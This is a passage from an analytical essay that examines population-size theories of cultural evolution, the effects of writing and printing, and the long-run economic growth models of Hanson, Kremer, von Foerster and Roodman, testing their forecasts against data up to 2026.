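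Studies on the mainland disagree. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population against another cause, such as the risk of running out of food. Two supported the effect of population and six did not. The two positive studies were Kline and Boyd's and one led by Mark Collard, himself one of the critics, on 45 food-producing societies. A related study by Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), also found that population predicted toolkits, among 40 groups of farmers and herders. Most of the negative results come from studies of hunter-gatherers.

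The critics think specialisation might explain the result for farmers. Larger societies can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who become skilled because they practise all day. If so, a craft may improve even as fewer people learn it, which is the opposite of what Henrich's model predicts.

Henrich and colleagues instead attribute the hunter-gatherer results to counting the wrong people. The theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge, but the studies counted only the local group. One study treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate societies, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and met for yearly rituals. The population figures were also poor. The source behind most of these studies agreed with careful counts for only one of fifteen Californian communities. It gave the North Foothills Yokuts 360 people, while the careful count gave 3,900.

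This is a convincing reason to discount the negative results, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can always blame a failed prediction on unrecorded contacts. The theory gets real support only from cases where researchers know who could learn from whom.

The two sides also disagree about whom people copy. Vaesen and colleagues report simulations in which larger populations have no advantage if everyone copies their parents or follows the majority. They also say that field studies of small societies show people learning mostly from their parents. Henrich had already allowed for this in 2004. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time, and their parents otherwise, skill changes *p* times as fast, but the critical population stays the same. A little learning from experts is therefore enough to restore the advantage of larger populations, although skill doesn't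 improve if people copy only their parents.

The evidence supports at least that small amount. Among the Aka of central Africa, most people say they learned their skills from a parent, yet young men learn to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters. In Siberia, the Khanty's traditional sledges could not withstand the strain of snowmobiles, so one man borrowed features from Russian horse-drawn sledges, and his design began to spread. Henrich and colleagues conclude that people typically learn the basics at home and later copy someone better if they can find one.

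### Experiments on group size and connection

In the laboratory, researchers can control who learns from whom. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published by Maxime Derex and colleagues in 2013, players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 watched demonstrations of how to draw a simple arrowhead, which earned little, and a complicated fishing net, which earned more. They then played repeated rounds and could see how well the others in their group had done. By the last round, eight of the fifteen pairs were making only arrowheads, as were five of the twelve groups of four, two of the twelve groups of eight and one of the twelve groups of sixteen.

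This looks like a small-scale version of what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a player alone would have an 80% chance of making only arrowheads. If everyone played independently, the chance that nobody made nets would be 64% in a pair and 3% in a group of sixteen. The observed results were close to these figures. Individual players in larger groups made nets somewhat more often, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

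So the larger groups kept the harder skill mainly because they had more members who might remember it. Derex replies that this is how population size is supposed to work, and Henrich's model does rely on the best member of a larger group being more skilled. But the result concerns remembering a skill, so it is weak evidence that larger groups also improve skills faster.

Other experiments tested directly whether larger groups improve more. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi) tested 80 people on jigsaw puzzles and found that larger groups did better over successive rounds of learners. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite with paper planes. Participants saw the planes of one, two or four earlier participants before making their own.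 Seeing more planes gave people access to better ones, but flight distance improved over the generations only when each person saw the work of just one earlier participant. Even then, it improved no more than it did for people practising alone. The researchers suspect that people struggled to hold several designs in mind at once.

The critic Martens suggested that the larger groups would have done better if participants had known whose planes to copy. In their *Reply to Martens*, Fay and colleagues call this plausible but untested. If the suggestion is right, more communication helps only when people also have a way to choose whom to learn from.

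Too many links can also do harm by reducing the variety of ideas. In 2016 Derex and Robert Boyd compared groups of the same size in a computer game that rewarded combining different lines of discovery. In some groups, everyone could always see everyone else's work. In others, the players worked in smaller subgroups that were only partly connected. Members of the fully connected groups copied whoever was ahead, so they soon all worked on similar solutions and got stuck. The partly connected groups kept several approaches alive and later combined them into complex solutions that no fully connected group found.

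Complete connection increases *N* in Henrich's model but reduces the variety that β represents. The model does not include this reduction, because in it more learners always help. The experiment shows that linking everyone to everyone can slow discovery, but the game's design made variety unusually valuable, so the result cannot establish how much connection is best for a real society.

### What writing adds

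In Henrich's model, a skill exists only in the people who practise it. If one generation learns it badly, the next has worse experts to copy. Objects and texts can interrupt this decline. Henrich and colleagues describe a weaving technique in Tonga that impressed Captain Cook's expedition and then disappeared after European contact. Weavers have begun to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

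Henrich's model does not include books, but we can work out what effect they would have. A skill with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550 learners, so without records it decays in a society that has only 1,000. If the best netmaker leaves a manual that people can learn from as well as they would from a living expert, each generation starts again from the same high standard, and bad copies do no lasting harm. After five generations, 5,000 people have tried to copy the expert, and on average the best of them has done slightly better than the original. That person can then write the next manual. Because past learners now count towards the 4,550 needed, the society improves, though slowly.

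However, a manual rarely teaches as well as a person, particularly for physical skills. A proof or a tax record is easier to write down than the right way to tie a net. This fits Stevan Harnad's view that science gained more from writing than literature did, and it suggests that writing would have improved most crafts only a little.

The history of states provides large-scale evidence about writing. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) used Seshat, a databank that describes past societies century by century. They studied 285 polities (states and smaller political units) from 30 regions, each with nine scores for features such as population, territory, writing and money. The nine scores mostly rise together, and this shared rise accounts for 77% of the differences between polities. Shin and colleagues also calculated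 a measure that is higher the more advanced a polity's writing, texts and money are for its size.

The second measure falls, rises and then falls again as polities become more complex. Shin and colleagues interpret this as three stages. At first, polities mainly grow in population and territory. After reaching what the researchers call the Scale Threshold, they mainly improve their writing, texts and money. After a later Information Threshold, they mainly grow in size again. Upper Egypt was near the first threshold around 3600 BC. Japan's Kansai region crossed the second between AD 400 and 500, and by 600 it had a national treasury, Chinese script and a formal law code.

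If this is right, a state grows until it can't keep track of its affairs, adopts better records, and can then grow further. That counts against the Foresight Institute's claim that information comes first.

But the pattern is faint. The second measure accounts for only 6% of the differences between polities, and Shin and colleagues found the stages mainly by inspecting graphs. The order of events also doesn't prove that better records caused the later growth. The Inca fit the pattern poorly, since the Cuzco region under their rule passed the Information Threshold with an extremely low score on the second measure. They governed a large empire with the *quipu*, a system of knotted cords. The sample also leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs, who would matter for any claim that American societies stayed small because they lacked writing.

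More recent work has not yet provided an independent check on the thresholds. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and statistical studies of history, covers eight quantitative studies of how societies became complex. Six of them use Seshat. One follow-up links the thresholds to "scalar stress", the strain that growth puts on a group's ability to make decisions. This is a plausible cause, but it doesn't show whether the thresholds would appear in other data.

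### Printing and the growth of cities

Printing is easier to study than writing because historians know when each European city got its first press. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar used these dates in 2011 and found that cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60% faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities without one.

Dittmar tested whether printers had chosen cities that were about to prosper. The printing cities had not been growing faster beforehand. He also used the spread of printing outwards from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked and the first printers learned the trade. Cities closer to Mainz tended to get presses earlier, for reasons that had little to do with their own prospects. Dittmar found that cities that got presses because they were near Mainz also grew faster afterwards. This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any available for writing.

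Still, this evidence is about where people lived, and a city can grow by attracting merchants and craftsmen from a neighbouring city. Its gain is then partly the neighbour's loss. Dittmar notes that economists had found no sign of an effect from printing in figures for whole economies. An increase of 60% is also small compared with the jumps that Robin Hanson counts as singularities, in which growth became at least 60 times as fast.

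### A loop or a series of steps?

Good's kind of explosion requires each gain in knowledge to make the next one easier or faster. Henrich's basic formula lacks this feedback, because the change in skill depends on α, β and *N* but not on how much skill people already have. If those three numbers stay fixed, skill grows linearly. In the model, a new medium that links more people or makes copying easier raises the growth rate once, and skill then grows at the new rate until something else changes.

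A feedback loop can form if knowledge in turn changes one of the three numbers, most likely through population. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, argue that larger populations have more inventors and lose fewer skills by chance, while better technology lets the population grow. They think this loop roughly fits the last ten thousand years or so. It does not easily explain the period before that, when people with large brains lived for perhaps 150,000 years and invented very little.

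The strength of the loop depends on how much each additional person contributes. In Henrich's formula that contribution shrinks quickly, because the number of learners, *N*, appears only as a logarithm. Going from one million learners to two million adds as much to the speed of improvement as going from one thousand to two thousand. If population rises in proportion to skill, skill grows only slightly faster than linearly. Even if population doubles with every fixed gain in skill, the growth is exponential, not hyperbolic. In the economist Michael Kremer's model the loop is much more explosive, because the model assumes that twice as many people have twice as many useful ideas. The Pacific islands look closer to Henrich's version, although counting kinds of fishing tool is a crude measure of knowledge, and a small improvement in skill might feed a great many people.

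Knowledge can also slow its own growth, because the more there is to know, the more of their limited lifetimes people must spend learning it. Henrich and colleagues cite a simulation by Alex Mesoudi that includes this limit. In it, larger populations still built up more complex culture, but nobody could keep absorbing more indefinitely. Part of the benefit of writing and print may therefore have been to keep growth from stalling, by letting people look things up and specialise.

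The communication version of the argument would be strongest if better media helped people invent still better media. There is some sign of this, since about 4,800 years passed between writing and Gutenberg's press, and only about 550 between the press and computer networks. But this compares only two gaps, and printing also needed paper, metalworking and a market for books. Nobody has shown that better media were the main reason the second gap was shorter.

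On present evidence, language, writing and print look more like a series of one-time gains than a self-reinforcing loop. The best-supported loop works through food and births, so its speed is limited by how long children take to grow up, however fast people exchange ideas.

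## Does economic history fall into a few growth modes, each faster than the last?

Robin Hanson thinks the record of population and output divides into a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy grew at a roughly constant rate. In the model he prefers, the economy grew more than a hundred times as fast in each mode as in the one before. If that pattern continues, the world economy could double every few weeks in the next mode. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

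### Estimating output in the Stone Age

Hanson took most of his figures from DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), which multiplies population by income per head. Population estimates already existed, but income estimates went back only to 1820. For earlier years, DeLong relied on a pattern from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, when average world income was about $1,165 higher for each additional percentage point of yearly population growth. He assumed that earlier populations had also grown faster when people were richer, and inferred income from population growth. The resulting income per head stays between about $90 and $150 until 1650, so almost all the earlier growth in estimated output comes from population growth.

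DeLong also adjusted for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on things nobody could buy in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of output per head since then by four. He called this choice somewhat arbitrary and also published figures without the adjustment. It adds two doublings to the industrial era and none to earlier eras.

Hanson used the adjusted series from 10,000 BC onwards. For earlier dates, he replaced DeLong's figures, which relied on forty-year-old speculations, with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Those two estimates are the only data points from before 10,000 BC in the finished series of 54.

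With so few points, the hunting era's doubling time can be worked out by hand. Growing from 10,000 people to 500,000 takes 5.6 doublings, or one about every 220,000 years over a span of 1.25 million years. Growing from there to 4 million people in 10,000 BC takes three more, one every 247,000 years. The two rates are close, but the population could have crashed and recovered many times between the dates. The newer estimates come from researchers who said only that they could not reject steady exponential growth, which is a weaker claim than having found it.

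The choice of prehistoric estimates also affects the results. Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, quotes Hanson's results from before he changed the prehistoric data. In that earlier version, the hunting economy doubled every 130,000 years, while the figures for farming and industry were almost the same as in the later one.

### Adding exponentials together

Hanson's simplest model treats world output as a sum of sectors, each growing exponentially at its own rate. If farming starts at a thousandth of the size of hunting and doubles every 860 years, while hunting hardly grows, farming catches up after ten doublings, or 8,600 years. Halfway through, farming is still only about 3% of the size of hunting, so total output has barely changed. Over the last few doublings, growth in total output speeds up towards the farming rate, although neither sector's own growth rate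 has changed.

A sum of three exponentials fitted the data visibly badly, so Hanson used four. He named three of them, but the other, which doubled every 58 years, seemed necessary only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a sum of exponentials allows. He therefore tried combining the sectors in a different way that needs only three. The table gives both results.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest part from | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred model | Largest part from |
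|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both models oddly imply that the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, as Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. At 909 years per doubling, farming in 2,000,000 BC would have been about 2,200 doublings smaller than in 5000 BC, which is far less than a single seed.

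Hanson can read the formula less literally. He suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may give people more chances to discover one. Either would explain why nobody farmed two million years ago. But the fitted formula contains no such threshold, so its good fit is not evidence that one exists.

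### Sharp and gradual transitions

To do without the unnamed mode, Hanson combined an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

*C*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = (*x*^a + *y*^a)^(1/a)

The power *a* controls how suddenly the economy switches from one mode to the next. When *a* is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When *a* is very large, output equals whichever mode is larger, so the economy switches the moment the new mode overtakes the old. As *a* approaches 0, the switch becomes endlessly slow. Hanson interprets a power above 1 to mean that the modes substitute for each other, and a power below 1 to mean that each makes the other more productive.

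The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, in which the new mode has the weight

*w* = *y*^a / (*x*^a + *y*^a)

Each time the new mode doubles relative to the old, the ratio of its weight to the old mode's grows by a factor of 2^a. For the new mode's weight to rise from 10% to 90%, that ratio must grow 81-fold, which takes about 6.3/a doublings.

In Hanson's best fit, *a* is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, so the changeover takes 2.6 doublings of the farming economy, or about 2,400 years. For the change from farming to industry, *a* is only 0.094, so the changeover takes 67 doublings of 6.3 years each, or roughly 430 years, from the early 1800s to the 2230s. With an ordinary sum (*a* = 1), it would have taken about 40 years.

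Hanson has a plausible explanation for the difference. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting. But better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES model. He fitted the logarithms of output, so these percentages presumably refer to those. They cannot be errors in output itself, because DeLong's series grew only 13% between AD 1 and 600, while a doubling time of 909 years implies 58%, so the curve must miss by much more than 2% somewhere in those centuries. Hanson attributes the main errors to swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which the model leaves out.

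The fit is also less impressive than it sounds because each model has eight adjustable numbers. A curve with 54 of them could pass through every data point without explaining anything. Hanson's best hyperbolic curve, in which growth accelerates continuously, has an error of 10% but far fewer adjustable numbers. In a comment on the essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman says that hardly anyone in this field, including Hanson, deals systematically with how to measure how well a curve fits.

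### Brains before hunting, science before industry

Output can't grow before there is anyone to produce it, so Hanson looked for something else that grew steadily before the hunting era. He chose the size of the largest animal brains. Over the past 550 million years, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years. Brain size relative to body size, measured as brain volume divided by body volume to the power 2/3, doubled about every 50 million years. Adding the two rates, with body size counting for two-thirds, gives

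1/50 + (2/3 × 1/70) ≈ 1/34

The largest brains therefore doubled 16 times, about once every 34 million years. Hanson includes them because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

The pattern looks much more regular when brain growth is added as an earlier mode. In the CES model, hunting grew about 150 times as fast as brains, farming about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. But Hanson concedes that brain size does not translate directly into output. He also could have used other measures, such as the mass of the largest animal alone, which would have made growth speed up by a factor of more than 300 at the change to hunting.

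Hanson looked for the cause of the industrial mode in much the same way. He says that many activities grow faster than the economy, but nearly all of them slow down as the economy's size begins to limit them. On rare occasions, one keeps its pace and changes everything else until the whole economy grows at its rate. He therefore looked for something that was already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the economy was.

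Like the Foresight Institute, Hanson points to science, where publishing was already doubling every 15 years when world output still took about a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. He suggests that farming societies spread seeds and tools from neighbour to neighbour, whereas industrial societies spread knowledge among specialists in the same subject, even if they lived far apart. In terms of the collective brain, science connected the people who had the most to teach one another.

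Hanson says the matching growth rates only weakly support this attractive idea. Different measures of science grew at different speeds, and the two models give industry quite different doubling times. With so many figures to compare, some were likely to match by chance.

### From fifteen years to a few weeks

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next speed-up will resemble earlier ones. In the CES model, the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks. Dividing this by 144, 150 or 250 gives the next mode a doubling time of 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

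The precision comes from choosing the CES model. The sum of exponentials fits Hanson's past data nearly as well, but it splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller steps, with speed-ups of about 15 and 4. If the next speed-up is as small as those, the economy will double in one year or in four years. If it is as large as the earlier ones, the doubling will take about three to five weeks. So the two models' forecasts differ by a factor of 150.

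His published forecasts have varied too:

| Date | Next doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| May 2000 | "Weeks, not years" | Within a century |
| December 2000 | "Days, not years" | Within a century |
| 2008 | A week to a month | Perhaps overdue, perhaps about 2075 |

The earliest forecast in the table comes from a message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998). *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), published the same month, used the supply and demand of investment to estimate that a change to much faster growth was about a century and a half away.

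Hanson's forecast became more extreme between May and December 2000, but he worded it more cautiously. In May he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that the world would probably see a dramatic change within a century. In the December abstract, as given by Hanson, the historical pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear. His description of the past hardly changed, with each mode still multiplying output by a few hundred and growing about a hundred times as fast as the one before.

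Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum divides a 15-year doubling time by a range of 60 to 250 and gives the result as a week to a month. The correct result is between three weeks and three months. Hanson's figure is roughly what one gets by starting from the 6.3-year doubling time of the CES model.

Even if the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as earlier ones, two cases are weak evidence of how large it will be. A third case is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so the chance that it falls between the first two is one in three. Counting brains as an earlier mode gives three cases and raises the chance that the next falls within their range to one in two. The range of 60 to 250 therefore has at best an even chance of containing the next speed-up.

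In 2008 Hanson also asked what could speed up growth so much. He suggested a cheap replacement for human labour, which would affect nearly everything because wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He thought the most likely way to get one within a century was to copy human brains into computers. Even radical nanotechnology would not be enough, he argued, because it would only make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of the American economy.

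### Counting doublings to find a date

Hanson estimated when the next mode might begin by counting how many times output had doubled in each era. In the 2008 article he gave nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. If every era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next transition is overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next transition should come by around 2075.

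DeLong's adjustment for new goods accounts for two of industry's ten doublings. Without it there would be eight, which is between the totals for farming and hunting, and the next transition would be roughly due rather than overdue. For six more doublings to fit between 2008 and the later date, 2075, each would have to take about 11 years. World output now takes about 22 years to double, so six doublings from 2008 would last until about 2140.

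In Hanson's May 2000 paper, the projected date of the next growth mode varies widely with the method. In the CES model, counting doublings of total output gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, while counting only doublings of the dominant mode gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. The sum of exponentials gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. Three of these ten dates had already passed when the paper was published, and the other seven span 130 years.

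Hanson did not expect the speed-ups to continue forever. He thought that after one more mode, the economy would probably reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. Roodman notes that a series of ever-shorter modes would reach infinite output at a finite date, even though growth within each mode is only exponential.

### How well has the model predicted growth?

Hanson tested both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and then predicting the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in DeLong's series. The CES model, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data, but it put the date when industry would overtake the older mode at 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model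 was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

This counts in favour of the sum, but Hanson already knew how the century had turned out when he chose four exponentials. The years since 2000 are a fairer test because he could not have adjusted either model to fit them.

In the CES model, the older mode and industry have equal weight in 2020, so growth that year should be about 5.7%, midway between the tiny farming rate and industry's 11.6% a year. By 2026 it should have risen to about 5.9%. Forecasts for 2026 are much lower. The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects world growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the International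 Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026, after 3.5% in 2025.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Hanson, because official figures leave out DeLong's adjustment for new goods, which would add about 0.7 percentage points a year and raise 3.2% to 3.9%. War and high energy prices also held back growth in 2026. But the model overestimates growth over a longer period too. Roodman notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. DeLong's adjustment would raise that increase to about 2.3-fold, which is still below the 2.7-fold increase the CES model implies.

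The sum of exponentials has an industrial mode that doubles every 15 years, which implies growth of about 4.7% in 2026. This is still too high, but the error is much smaller, and the model does not require growth to keep rising.

The failure matters for the forecast because nobody has ever seen the world economy double every 6.3 years. The figure comes from extending a very gradual curve far beyond the data. In the United States, which has long been close to the economic frontier, output per person has grown an average of only 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman. If industry's real doubling time is today's 22 years, it grew only about 41 times as fast as farming. Speed-ups of 41 to 250 times would then give the next mode a doubling time of one to six months, which is still extremely fast but much slower than doubling in two weeks.

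Slow growth in 2026 does not rule out a jump, because growth might look ordinary until very shortly before one. Hanson described a possible transition that first becomes noticeable in 2041. The growth rate that year would be 6% higher, so growth of 3.2% would become 3.4%, and the change a year earlier would be far too small to notice. Yet by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

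Hanson admitted in 2000 that such predictions sound fantastic, but argued that accurate predictions of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. This is a good reason not to dismiss the forecast just because it sounds strange, but it doesn't support the forecast, since most fantastic predictions turn out to be false.

Hanson has also been more cautious than the opening of his best-known article, from 2008, suggests. There he says he expects a change "more dramatic" than farming or industry, but he later wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that this was a bit too bold. In his last draft he had said only that such a change "may" come and might be "just as dramatic". He also writes in the article that we would be fools to expect all the patterns to continue, but that ignoring them also seems foolish.

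In a later post, Hanson still described history as a sequence of exponential growth modes, with similarly sudden transitions that brought similar speed-ups. One reader replied that forecasting a jump in growth "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction, because Hanson would be right even if the jump came in 2130, when most people who had read the forecast would be dead.

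## Is the record better described as one long acceleration?

Hanson treats farming and industry as separate growth modes, each a break with the past. Others see a single feedback loop in the same record. More people had more ideas, the ideas produced more food, and the food supported more people. If they are right, the agricultural and industrial revolutions were fluctuations in one long acceleration rather than separate explosions.

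Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a popular version of the long-acceleration view, plots how long the world economy took to double at each date, on a compressed timescale. For nearly all of history, the doubling times fall along an almost straight line that would reach zero early in the twenty-first century. A doubling time of zero would mean an infinite economy, so the pattern had to end, and the essay dates the end to 1960.

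### The doomsday formula

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted them with the formula

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that we can almost ignore it. Population is then 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, and it doubles whenever the time left halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that about 17.

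The three engineers expected this shape because people can communicate. In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, but people who communicate can act together against nature, and a larger group may do this better. The engineers therefore let the growth rate rise with population, an early version of the collective brain idea.

The table compares the formula with the population estimates that Kremer collected in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), plus a modern figure for 2000.

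| Year | Formula (millions) | Estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 170 |
| 1000 | 187 | 265 |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 |
| 1900 | 1,481 | 1,625 |
| 1960 | 2,792 | 3,019 |
| 1990 | 5,033 | 5,333 |
| 2000 | 6,885 | about 6,100 |

The formula gives little more than half the estimated population in antiquity, but it fits modern times much better. It was 8% too low in 1960, and the real population stayed ahead of it for the next three decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the forecast and its doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence to around 2000, when the formula was already 13% too high.

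The formula gives 205 billion people for the start of 2026 and infinitely many for 13 November. By December 2026 that date had passed, and a little over 8 billion people were alive. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported the forecast as serious, but Kremer and Roodman both take it for a joke, and the predicted date was indeed a Friday the thirteenth. It is still a puzzle why such a simple formula worked for as long as it did.

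### Kremer's loop

Kremer derives almost the same curve from two assumptions. The first comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who held that the food supply limits population. Suppose that output is

*Y* = *A* · *p*^α

where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is the number of people, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker on a fixed amount of land adds less than the one before. Income per head is then *A* · *p*^(α−1). Whenever income rises above the level needed to survive, call it *ȳ*, more children live, and the population grows until income falls back. So income stays at *ȳ*, and

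*p* = (*A*/*ȳ*)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, population rises with the cube of technology. A 1% improvement in farming technology then supports about 3% more people at the same standard of living.

The second assumption is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. A plough wears out faster if two families share it, but the idea of a plough does not. Technology's growth rate is then proportional to the number of people, or *g* · *p*, where *g* measures how inventive each person is. Combining the two assumptions gives

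growth rate of population = *g* · *p* / (1 − α)

Twice as many people grow twice as fast, which is hyperbolic growth.

The loop still makes growth faster than exponential under the much weaker assumption that each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so that each idea matters less as technology advances. The growth rate of population then rises with *p*^α, or roughly *p*^⅔.

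Kremer tested the prediction on 37 population figures going back to 1 million BC. The annual growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for every extra billion people, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds a similar pattern in DeLong's output figures. But DeLong estimated early incomes from Kremer's population growth rates, as Roodman points out, so the similarity adds less evidence than it seems to.

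Such a correlation also can't prove that larger populations led to more ideas. Technological progress might have sped up for some other reason and made the population grow faster.

### Regions cut off from one another

To separate the two explanations, Kremer compared regions that had lost contact with one another. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas largely separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. Kremer assumed that all of them began with similar technology and population density. The largest region would then have had the most inventors, so it should have been the most technologically advanced and the most densely populated when ships reconnected them. If technology advances regardless of population, land area should make no difference.

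The last column of the table shows the densities the model predicts when Kremer sets *g* to match the Old World's density.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

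Kremer ranks five regions by technology, and the order matches their land area: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. The Americas had cities and calendars. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

This evidence is clever and better than anything in the world totals, but it covers only five regions. A large landmass also offers more plants and animals to domesticate, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inventors. Tasmania's place at the bottom is also uncertain. It may have been more densely populated than Australia, and Kremer says the Tasmanians lacked fire-making, which other scholars dispute. The model predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas, and to match the Old World it needs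 a value of *g* more than six times what Kremer's figures for the whole world imply. Kremer suggests that differences in land quality and a poor starting estimate explain part of the gap. The regions support the claim that more people meant more ideas, but not the exact formula.

### Adding chance to the curve

Kremer's formula has no proper place for luck. A plague that delays an invention by a century also delays everything that would have followed from it. Roodman's 2020 paper builds this into the loop by borrowing mathematics that financial economists use for share prices. Roughly, the growth rate of world output is

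*s* · *Y*^*B* + δ + a random shock

where *Y* is output, *s* is a constant, and δ (delta) mainly covers the loss of old skills and equipment. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If *B* is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, using output figures from 10,000 BC to 2019, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. In simulations that start in 10,000 BC, one economy takes off by 3000 BC, while others still have not by AD 5000. In simulations that start from the actual output of 2019, half the economies reach infinite output by 2047, give or take 16 years. The chance that a simulated economy never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

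Roodman had hoped that adding chance to his model would make infinite output possible rather than certain. He doesn't expect output to become infinite, but he doesn't think the result is a quirk of curve-fitting either, because standard growth theory also produces it. His essay for Open Philanthropy gives the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, four times the output pays for four times the investment, so each of the four rises from 2 to 6. Because all four have tripled, output grows ninefold, to 36.

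Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. That assumption produces steady growth without explaining it. Roodman thinks the infinities mainly show that the economy is unstable and could either grow explosively or collapse. When his simulation includes natural resources that economic activity uses up, the take-off turns into a collapse.

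Roodman also checked whether chance could explain the industrial revolution. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated what might come next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was higher than in 90% of the simulations for those dates, even though those fits included the earlier surge. From 1990 onwards, all four figures were low compared with the simulations. Random shocks would be unlikely to produce three high results in a row followed by a run of low ones, so his own test is evidence against a perfectly smooth curve, and he accepts that the nineteenth century broke with the past.

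The low results matter more for the forecast. A curve with *B* at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. Forecasters expect just over 3% in 2026. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median predicted date for the explosion was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047. With DeLong's figures, which end in 2000, the median date was 2022.

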